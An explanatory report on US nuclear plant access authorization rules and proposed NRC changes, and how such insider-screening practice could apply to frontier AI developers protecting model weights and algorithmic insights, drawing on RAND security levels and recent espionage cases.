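# Transferring nuclear access authorization practice to frontier AI developers

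## What does nuclear access authorization require of a worker?

Access authorization is the process by which an organization decides whether to trust a person with unsupervised access to a sensitive place, system or asset. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, requires every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States to run an access authorization program. The company that runs the plant must investigate a person and judge them trustworthy and reliable before granting unescorted access, which is permission to enter the plant's protected area or the more sensitive vital areas without an escort. The checks continue for as long as the person has this access.

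Like nuclear plants, companies that develop frontier AI models have to decide which workers to trust. An employee with the right permissions could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The nuclear power industry has decades of practice in screening insiders, and its rules are public. Insiders are people with authorized access who could misuse it intentionally, under pressure or by mistake. Which rules an AI developer could sensibly borrow depends first on what those rules require of a worker.

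The nuclear rules mainly address radiological sabotage, which is deliberate damage that releases radiation. They also guard against theft or diversion of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), as the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) explains. Sabotage is the larger worry at an ordinary power plant because the fuel is enriched far below weapons grade.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 strongly influenced today's access rule. Three days later, and again that October, the NRC told plants to pay closer attention to who had access, and orders followed. The Federal Register (2009) notice that established the current rule lists more thorough background investigations among the results. Plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply with the rule.

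That rule is section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in the eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires "high assurance" that people with access are "trustworthy and reliable", such that they pose no unreasonable danger to the public or to national security. It specifies what an official must review before judging someone trustworthy and reliable, but does not define either term.

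### From application to badge

A contracting firm might hire a welder who has never worked at a nuclear plant to help with a refueling outage. The firm may carry out much of the investigation of the welder, but only the licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating license, may grant unescorted access.

No part of the investigation can start without the worker's signed consent. The worker has a right to see and correct the information investigators collect, and may withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawing ends the application, though investigators finish any check already under way and other licensees can see that the worker withdrew. A licensee may refuse access solely because a worker refuses consent, lies about their personal history or hides an earlier denial of access.

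Investigators then verify the welder's identity. They validate the Social Security number, or a foreign national's claimed immigration status, and check the fingerprint results against the claimed identity when they have them. For a first-time applicant, they also check employment over the past three years, or since the eighteenth birthday if that is more recent. They contact every employer from the last year. For the two years before that, they need to contact only the employer the welder worked for longest in each calendar month. They also ask what the welder did while unemployed. If a former employer has not answered within three business days, they record this and find another source.

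They review the welder's full credit history, partly to detect fraud or misuse of a Social Security number. They call references, who cannot be close family or members of the household, and ask about the welder's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. An official evaluates the entire criminal record, which the plant obtains through a fingerprint check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Section 73.57, the regulation on those checks, does not require licensees to send a request through the NRC if they already send the same one to the FBI under certain executive orders, according to the text at FindLaw.

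The welder then takes a standardized written psychological test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must set the thresholds for each scale in advance. A score beyond a threshold leads to a clinical interview, and people in the most sensitive jobs are interviewed whatever they score. The clinician's findings go to the plant's reviewing official, who weighs them with everything else.

A separate rule, Part 26 of Title 10, covers drug and alcohol testing. Its fitness-for-duty program also limits working hours to keep exhausted people off safety work. The welder gives a specimen before receiving access and then joins a pool for unannounced tests. The plant currently runs half as many random tests each year as there are people in the pool. Supervisors can also order a test for cause, and a worker who returns after a violation faces follow-up tests.

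According to the NRC, attempts to subvert the test make up 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations in a typical year. In most of these attempts, the donor hands in a substitute such as synthetic urine. A donor who refuses to provide a specimen, or fails to provide one without a medical reason, permanently loses authorization.

Random drug tests can detect use that colleagues miss, but a worker can remain on duty until the result arrives. *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) describes a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who gave a specimen for a random drug test on July 17, 2025. No supervisor had seen a reason to send him for a test. He was performing licensed duties two days later, before the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the cutoff on July 28. He tested positive again when he tried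 to regain access two months later.

Before receiving a badge, the welder must also complete training in behavioral observation and pass an exam on it. Behavioral observation is the practice of noticing and reporting signs that a colleague may be impaired or untrustworthy.

All of this information goes to the reviewing official, whom the licensee designates to decide on access. The official may not grant access until all the required information has been collected and supports a finding that the welder is trustworthy and reliable, but can refuse it sooner on any disqualifying fact. The collected information is valid for 30 days. Section 73.56 has no points system or list of disqualifying crimes, so the adjudication (the decision to grant, refuse or withdraw access) depends on one person's judgment of a file whose contents are prescribed.

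A welder whom the official turns down must receive the reasons and a chance to supply more information. The rule then provides for an "impartial and independent internal management review". Because the review is internal, the reviewers belong to the same company as the official. The welder has no access during the review.

### Keeping the badge

Once inside, the welder, like everyone in the program, must report questionable behavior and can be reported for it. Each report must reach the reviewing official, who reassesses the person concerned. If the official has reason to doubt that person's trustworthiness or reliability, access stops during the inquiry, even if nothing has been proved. Workers repeat the observation training or retake the examination about every 12 months.

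Supervisors review each worker at least once every 365 days. If a supervisor has not seen enough of a worker to form a reasonable opinion, the rule in the eCFR also requires an interview.

The welder must also promptly report any arrest, indictment, charge or conviction, or any other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance. The welder does not have to report parking violations or speeding tickets. The official must reconsider the welder's access on the day the report arrives.

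Periodic reinvestigation covers less than the initial investigation. For most workers, it consists of a criminal history update and a new credit check within five years of the last. People whose jobs give them unusual power over the plant's safety or defenses are reinvestigated within three years, and they also repeat the psychological assessment within five. This group includes reactor operators, armed guards, people who search for contraband, managers who grant access to others, systems administrators, and the information technology staff who secure plant networks. Anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security by electronic means needs authorization, even when working remotely.

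If any of these reviews is late, the licensee must withdraw the worker's access until the review is complete. The rule forbids the licensee from reporting this administrative withdrawal as a denial. Once the overdue review finds no problems, the licensee must remove anything in the worker's records that links them to the withdrawal.

A worker with a badge can enter only the vital areas where they have a continuing need to go. The plant keeps a list of these workers for each area, and a manager who directs their work must reapprove it at least every 31 days. A welder who is still trustworthy could therefore lose access to a pump room because the job there is done.

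### Leaving and coming back

When the outage ends, the welder leaves. Authorization lapses after more than 30 continuous days outside an approved program. What happens on return depends on the length of the gap:

| Time away | What the plant must do before or on return |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent and personal history again, and confirm identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the checks, and finish the employment inquiry within five business days of reinstatement |
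| More than a year, less than three | Cover the whole gap in the employment inquiry, and repeat the psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Start again from the beginning |

This sliding scale suits a workforce that moves from outage to outage. It works because licensees accept each other's checks and pool their records of access decisions. If a licensee finds that another has denied someone access, it may not let that person into a protected area, even under escort, unless the person passes the full initial process.

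### The stricter program for weapons work

A welder at a power plant does not need a security clearance, which is a government's finding that a person is eligible for classified information. The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, requires more of workers in its Human Reliability Program. The program, set out in Part 712 of Title 10, covers people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to weapons-usable quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as well as some who guard or transport them. They need both a Q clearance, roughly the department's equivalent of top secret, and the program's own certification. The certification must be renewed every year through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that covers mental health, a management evaluation and a security review. Under the power-plant rule, only the supervisor's review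 is annual.

The NRC has its own clearance requirement for certain facilities that hold special nuclear material. The rule text at FindLaw requires licensees to identify every position from which someone could steal or divert the material, or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation. Licensees must consider what the person could do alone, with an uncleared accomplice, and by ordering or coercing someone else to help.

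### The other layers

Vetting, the investigation of a person's identity, history and associations, is one layer of a plant's defenses. It covers the past, and a worker with a clean record may later take a bribe or give in to a threat against a relative. Observation is meant to catch such changes, but it depends on a colleague noticing something and being willing to report it.

The plant therefore limits what even an approved worker can do. Locks and the 31-day list keep people out of vital areas they don't need to enter. Guards search people, vehicles and materials for weapons and explosives at the entrance, so an approved worker who means harm still has to get these past the search. Escorts accompany visitors who lack authorization. For the most sensitive tasks, particularly those involving weapons and weapons-grade material, nuclear organizations use a two-person rule, which requires two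 authorized people to carry out or approve the action together. A lone saboteur would then need to recruit or deceive a second person who has passed the same checks. The plant also has barriers, detection equipment and, under the current rule as the NRC describes it, at least ten armed responders.

Nuclear plants do not rely on any single check to catch a determined spy, so it would be a mistake to reject a credit check or a psychological test because it would miss one. Each tool should be judged by how much it adds to the others and how much it burdens the people who go through it. The NRC's current rewriting of its rules is informative on both points.

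### What is in force and what is only proposed

Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump on May 23, 2025, told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It allowed nine months for proposals and eighteen for final rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The NRC published its security and fitness-for-duty proposal on June 26, 2026, about four months after the deadline for proposals.

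The NRC has since finished other parts of the program. One final rule lets reactor developers reuse data from government demonstration projects, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports. Another, the subject of the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, changes licensing hearings and came out on November 3, 2026. Neither concerns worker screening. No final version of the security rule appears to have come out by the start of December 2026, so the requirements described above still bind. These are the main changes that would affect workers like the welder:

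| Requirement | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the access program | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| Random drug and alcohol testing | 50 percent a year | 25 percent for most licensee employees; 50 percent for contractors and for employees in critical safety or security roles |
| Oral fluid in place of urine | Only when someone must observe the collection | For any test |
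| Credit recheck | Every five years, or three for sensitive jobs | None after the first check |
| Criminal history update | Every five years, or three for sensitive jobs | Less often where the plant joins continuous federal monitoring |
| Supervisor's annual review | Everyone | Only workers whom the supervisor sees too seldom to judge |
| Fitness-for-duty refresher training | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
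| Audit of the plant's access program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |

The change in the standard may be smaller than it sounds. The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that "high assurance" in security rules has the same practical meaning as "reasonable assurance" in safety rules, and that neither requires zero risk.

The cut in random testing is more contentious. If the draws are independent, a worker has about a 61 percent chance of going a year without a random test at a 50 percent testing rate, and about a 78 percent chance at 25 percent. The NRC points to some 35 years of data in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as licensee employees. According to Moltzen, New York State replied that the agency had offered no substantive analysis of the effects of halving the rate, and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also objected.

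New York has the better of this exchange, I think it is fair to say on the published reasoning alone.

The low rate among employees was measured under 50 percent random testing. If the prospect of a test deters some people from using drugs, the data cannot show what the rate would be under 25 percent testing. The comparison with contractors does suggest that the two groups differ, since both were tested at the same random rate. Moltzen's own figures are little help either way. Plants reported 1,174 violations in 2025, the highest total in five years, and a record 293 workers caught trying to cheat, but these are raw counts rather than rates, and they do not separate employees from contractors.

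The NRC wants to keep the first credit check, which it considers important to the initial access decision, but drop later ones because experience has shown that they add little. It argues that criminal history updates and behavioral observation are better at revealing later trouble. It would also reward plants for joining services such as the FBI's Rap Back, which automatically notifies a subscriber when someone who has passed a fingerprint check has new criminal activity on record. A plant using such a service could learn of an arrest soon after it happened, even if the worker didn't report it.

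The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the package as a whole would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorist attack to save money. NRC Chairman Ho K. Nieh said in the agency's announcement that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The agency does expect savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, but that estimate covers the changes to physical security as well as those to worker screening.

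A lighter version of access authorization is already law. Certain new reactors licensed under Part 53, a framework that the NRC completed in March 2026, may follow the eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* instead of section 73.56. Their workers need no psychological assessment, and the plant can replace full training in behavioral observation with brief guidance on reporting questionable conduct. The June proposal would let other plants do the same if their owners can show that no attacker within the assumed threat could cause a radiation release above set dose limits, even if no guards or operators intervened. The NRC reasons that people at such a plant need less vetting because they could do less damage.

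## What do AI developers need to protect, and from which insiders?

The NRC is willing to vet people less where they could do less damage. An AI developer applying that reasoning would ask what each worker could damage or take. Copying is a greater worry than sabotage because the original file stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft for months, and nobody can take the copy back. A thief would most want model weights and algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems).

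### Weights and insights

RAND, an American research organization, focused first on model weights. It based its framework for securing them largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies (RAND, 2024).

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, and a transfer that large is easier to notice and stop than a small one. Few people need to read the weights directly, because engineers can usually work with a model by sending it requests through an interface that doesn't allow copying. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a small number of servers and off laptops, which RAND expects from the second of its five security levels upward.

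Weights are worth this trouble because they are the finished product. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Someone who steals the weights pays none of this, but needs enough hardware to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which they may be able to infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

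Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to know-how. The paper covers anything new that materially improves an AI system, from a way of cleaning training data to a trick for running a finished model more cheaply. It excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public.

An insight can exist in several places at once. A training recipe might be in the code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of the people who wrote it, so securing the code alone would not protect it. Some insights take a lot of code to express, such as a custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. Others can be explained in a few sentences and may be just as valuable. Experts who took part in the study said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which today's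 language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Knowing what doesn't work is also valuable. A researcher who has seen a dozen expensive experiments fail can keep a new employer from repeating them, even without taking any files.

Plutonium is in some ways easier to guard than an AI developer's secrets. It has mass, it sits in a known place, and a thief has to carry it past someone. Model weights are slightly similar, since the developer knows where the file is and can watch the connections leading out of it. The developer has no comparable way to watch for an insight leaving in a researcher's memory.

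Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains afterward. According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a roughly threefold gain each year. Using stolen insights requires chips, data and skilled engineers, so the likely users are rival developers and governments, although a less capable thief could still sell to them.

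### Five levels of attacker

RAND has one ladder of protection for weights, SL1 to SL5, and another for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level describes the security that experts think necessary to stop a particular class of attacker, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. Both ladders use the same five classes:

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Upper limit of resources for one operation |
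|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money and skill but start with access |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover |
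| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5, the top level, than for the others. A level 4 system can "likely" thwart most attacks in the class it is meant to resist, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do the same for its own class.

Insiders share level 3 with criminal gangs because RAND judges that a robust defense against either takes a similar investment. This placement fits an engineer who copies files on the way to a new job, but it fits less well when a foreign intelligence service has recruited the engineer. The recruited engineer may have the same badge and permissions as an honest colleague, but the service has professionals to plan the theft and money to reward it. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate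 in a job, all of which let a state at level 4 or 5 work through an insider.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think planted employees are difficult to detect, so at ISL4 they rely mainly on limiting how much any one person can reach. They call for security clearances, or an equivalent check, only at ISL5 and only for access to certain insights, and they consider even that an imperfect defense.

Some insiders cause harm without meaning to. The experts in the 2026 study gave their highest priority to threats that work through people, including employees who accidentally reveal sensitive information at a conference or over dinner. A nuclear plant's fitness-for-duty checks would not identify a researcher who is sober and well rested but talks too freely.

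A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales. It might choose SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights if it judges that a foreign government is more likely to target the weights. RAND lets the developer choose the levels and decide which insights deserve protection.

The insight ladder is based on the judgment of a small panel of experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in person and ten asynchronously. The researchers also conducted eight 45-minute interviews. Experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated, and the researchers combined these into scores on a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defenses' to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

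The resulting list has 44 attack methods, 38 of them from the 2024 work on weights. Most of the six additions have little to do with hacking. They include former employees, skillful questioning in conversation, surveillance inside the building, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The scores record what experts think an attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. The researchers also consulted published cases of theft and espionage, but those leave out thieves nobody caught. The panel was also not very representative of the staff these rules would cover. It had eight people from security engineering and security leadership and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

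This imbalance matters most when weighing security against research speed. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would slow research and that strong attackers make them necessary, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown. They also split by profession over physical defenses such as shielded rooms, which most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered essential and some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted. Their agreement that insiders are a primary risk deserves more weight because both groups shared it.

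### The cases so far

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google software engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. When the Justice Department charged him in March 2024, it alleged that he had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies based in China.

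According to the indictment, he already worked at Google when he began copying files in May 2022, and the company did not detect an upload to a personal account until December 2023. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own firm.

He had not yet begun his second career when he was hired, so a pre-hire check would have had to predict it. Criminal history updates would not have helped either, unless he had already been arrested. Behavioral observation had a better chance, because running a company in another country takes time and travel that a supervisor or colleague might notice. A monthly review of which files he needed, like the 31-day review of who needs access to a nuclear plant's vital areas, might also have reduced the number of files he could copy.

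In an earlier case, a court sentenced a former Twitter employee in 2022 to 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said at his trial that he had passed on private information about users associated with critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. A nuclear plant's credit check might reveal debts that make a person easier to bribe, but it is less suited to detecting a bribe, which tends to improve a person's finances.

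In the best-known recent case, the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The accused, an OpenAI engineer, pleaded not guilty on November 6, and the charge is still unproven.

The OpenAI engineer had worked at the company since July 2025 but was not authorized to enter the executive conference room or join its meetings, according to the complaint as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors say he used an internal tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. They also allege that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

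OpenAI's security team found the device on September 30, about two days after the engineer allegedly installed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that it was the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates. Prosecutors say he entered the room on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found a similar device that day in a bag he had left in another room. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

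His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The two sides also disagree about his family's travel. The FBI says that he, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the wife and child. The defense replies that this man is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem (ITHome, *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

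In a November motion, the defense said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. On November 24, a magistrate judge ruled that the defendant could leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to CNBC, as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

If the allegations are true, the most useful nuclear measure would have been a locked door. Nuclear plants admit only people on a list to their vital areas, and the company could have protected the conference room the same way. A plant-style search could easily have missed a thumb-sized recorder, because plant guards look for weapons and explosives. A background check might well have found nothing, since the engineer had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had long worked in Silicon Valley. A colleague who knew he had no reason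 to be near that room could have reported him, if the company had taught staff to report such things.

The lawsuits over departing staff are probably more typical of the insider problem. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. xAI made a similar claim when it sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. Because these companies are competitors, each has a commercial reason to describe the other's conduct in the worst light.

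These suits allege access that employees had through their jobs, and disputes over what someone took to a new employer tend to surface around the time they leave. Nuclear practice is little help at that point. Cutting off access stops a former welder from doing further harm inside a plant, but it does nothing about files or ideas that have already left an AI developer with a researcher. The nuclear tool that might help is the area list, applied before employees resign so that they have less to take with them.

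Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that the traditional approach is to verify a person's identity and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops later. The Google case supports his claim, though he has a commercial interest in making it.

### What developers do now

OpenAI has given many of its staff access to much of its work. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, for a November 2026 investigation carried by NDTV, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository and that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. The repository's size may once have discouraged spies, but an AI agent can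 now search it for them.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the main repository does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of Reuters' sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI says it has separated the weights and its most sensitive work from the material its staff share, and its critics are describing the shared material. That material may still include useful insights, because a valuable technique can look like ordinary code. By the critics' account, the practice is much less strict than the plant's rule that workers may enter only the areas their jobs require.

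Wide internal access also helps outsiders. In 2023, a hacker took details of GPT-4 after reaching Slack channels that OpenAI says were open to the whole company. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach some internal systems, including the main repository. Vetting would not have stopped them, since the employees whose accounts they used had done nothing disloyal. Tighter limits on what each account could open would have reduced what they found.

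Anthropic has had a similar problem. In October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic account records. The startup was taking part in Anthropic's own program for finding weaknesses and got in through outside software that Anthropic used for functions such as human resources, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026).

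Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. A company can reassign engineers quickly, but moving so many shows that managers thought much work remained.

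OpenAI trains its staff to recognize approaches by spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and begins asking about work. Trainers also warn about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and people who use romance or sex to get close to a target. They tell employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit and to wipe whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, the Journal reported.

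This training is well suited to protecting insights, which a friendly stranger at a playground can collect a sentence at a time. But it mostly teaches employees to be suspicious of people outside the company, whereas behavioral observation at a nuclear plant requires workers to notice changes in their coworkers. Teaching suspicion of outsiders doesn't address an employee who is knowingly helping a foreign government.

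Companies have also begun to hire people who used to do this work for governments. By early 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Hiring Detective to Find Who's Leaking Its Precious Info*. In June 2024, it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board. In August 2025, Anthropic launched a national security advisory council, to which it has added a former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity director, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times.

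Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens* gives 9 counterintelligence recruits at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's figure rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Dagens PS took the numbers from Fortune, but according to Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026), they came from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the job market, and Reuters compiled them.

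It is less clear whether the numbers count hires or job postings. Dagens PS and Amar Ujala describe people the companies hired, while Reuters' own article, citing Revelio, reports a rise in the roles companies post. A posting can stay unfilled or appear more than once, so it is safer to treat the figures as evidence of demand than as the size of a security team. Either way, the figures rise steeply from a very low base.

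Some developers have started to divide their buildings as well. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its superintelligence researchers in a building that other staff cannot enter, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures resemble a plant's vital areas more closely than anything Reuters' sources described in OpenAI's code.

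Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. In a filing before its stock market listing, it also warned investors about applicants with false identities and about states and competitors that might pressure existing staff. A company's description of its own vetting is weak evidence of how thorough that vetting is, and nuclear licensees have to satisfy a regulator that theirs is thorough.

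Executives are insiders too, and they are often well informed. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, told Reuters that about 90 percent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy cultivating an executive. That figure is his impression, but Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, described a related weakness, which is that security teams cannot veto what executives do. At a nuclear plant, managers who grant access to others are reinvestigated more often than most workers.

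## Who at an AI developer would need authorization?

A nuclear plant decides how closely to vet people based on the areas they may enter and the duties they hold. An AI developer has fewer restricted areas by which to classify its staff. What a worker could do there depends mostly on their account permissions and partly on what they know.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the federal government develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and cites the NRC's rules as a precedent for any changes in employment law this might require. A developer would still have to identify those staff. A good starting point is the NRC's test for facilities that hold special nuclear material, which is based on what the person in each job could do alone, with an accomplice, or by ordering someone else to help.

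### Sorting the jobs

The table below applies that test to an AI developer. The groups and their treatment are a proposal based on the nuclear rules and RAND's benchmarks and do not describe any company's current practice.

| Group | What one person could do | Closest nuclear counterpart | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can read or copy complete weights | Take the finished model | Workers who handle weapons-usable material | Full authorization, frequent review, no work alone |
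| Administrators of identity systems, encryption keys and logs | Open the door for themselves or others, then erase the record | Systems administrators and managers who grant access | Full authorization, and a second person for sensitive changes |
| Data-center technicians | Remove a drive or attach a device to a server | Workers in vital areas | Authorization to work unaccompanied; an escort otherwise |
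| Researchers who know training recipes | Carry methods away in their heads | None that is close | Authorization and compartments |
| Executives | Order an exception, or reveal plans from across the company | Managers who grant access | Authorization, but no access to weights by virtue of rank |
| Contractors | Whatever their accounts allow | Outage workers | The same checks as employees in the same job, or an escort |
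| Everyone else | Leak what internal systems show them | Workers outside the protected area | Ordinary hiring checks |

The group with access to weights can be small. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work on them directly inside an isolated network, and 100 run their own programs against them on a server that limits how much data comes out. That is at most 170 people, if no one belongs to more than one group.

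RAND's SL4 would require an insider-threat program for everyone with access to the company's internal systems, at least as strong as the one the government requires for classified data. People with direct access to weights would also need to be in a program modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

Administrators would need authorization even though they may never open a file of weights. Someone who runs the identity system, which determines what each account can open, could give any account permission to read the weights, and someone who controls the encryption keys could unlock a stolen copy. The nuclear rules already treat systems administrators as a sensitive group, and an AI developer has even more reason to do so. A developer can also remove some of their power. For example, at SL4, RAND recommends hardware that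 prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs.

Data-center technicians can do harm without any network permissions because they have physical access to the machines. Nevo would admit only vetted people to a highly secure data center, and only if the site needs them to operate. Many technicians work for a cloud company rather than the developer, which can leave their status unclear. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" in Anthropic's safety policy plainly does not cover employees of Amazon or Google who have persistent access to machines that process weights. The label matters because the policy promised less protection against insiders. A developer could avoid this dispute by grouping people according to what they can access, regardless of who employs them.

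The same goes for contractors. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Using a model is less serious than holding its weights, but the case shows that an account can give access to people the developer never vetted. RAND would give no outside service access to weights at SL3 or above. Some outsiders, such as evaluators who test models before release, do need some form of access. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, offers an Access–Risk Matrix for third parties.

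Executives rarely need access to model weights, so a developer can leave them off the list. Their authority is harder to deal with, because an executive who wants a copy for a demonstration might pressure an engineer into skipping a step, and corporate security teams often cannot refuse. At SL4, RAND would give the security team a veto, formally and in practice, over decisions that might weaken security. At SL5, senior officials would also get guards and counterintelligence support in case someone threatens them.

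The last group, everyone else, may be very small at first. If most employees can search a shared repository that contains valuable techniques, they belong in the same group as the researchers who know training recipes. The company then has to either vet nearly all its staff or restrict what they can open. It should restrict access first, since that reduces the number of people who need vetting.

### Working under a digital escort

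Software can restrict someone who needs to use a model but doesn't need to hold its weights, much as an escort at a nuclear plant would.

The simplest way to let researchers use a model without seeing its weights is the ordinary interface for sending it requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, requires more. RAND describes a pair of interfaces that would let trusted researchers train without seeing the weights. One accepts numerical inputs and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Gradients are the values used to work out how to adjust a model during training.

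Interfaces like these need careful checking. If a program returns even a single weight on request, someone could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like on a server with a cap on its output. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as one example, and at that rate it would take about 285 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. Its more generous example allows one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 83 years to remove the model, but all 50 researchers together could do it in 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the 20 months to two months or less. The allowance therefore protects much better against one thief than against an attacker who controls many accounts.

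For work that needs the most flexibility, RAND suggests an isolated network in a room that no storage device can enter or leave. Engineers inside could work with the weights without restriction. This setup costs more and is difficult to provide for a large staff.

Some jobs fit none of these arrangements. If a vendor has to repair a server, an authorized employee could watch the session and approve each command before it runs. The employee would need to understand the commands, just as a plant escort needs to know which valves a visitor shouldn't touch.

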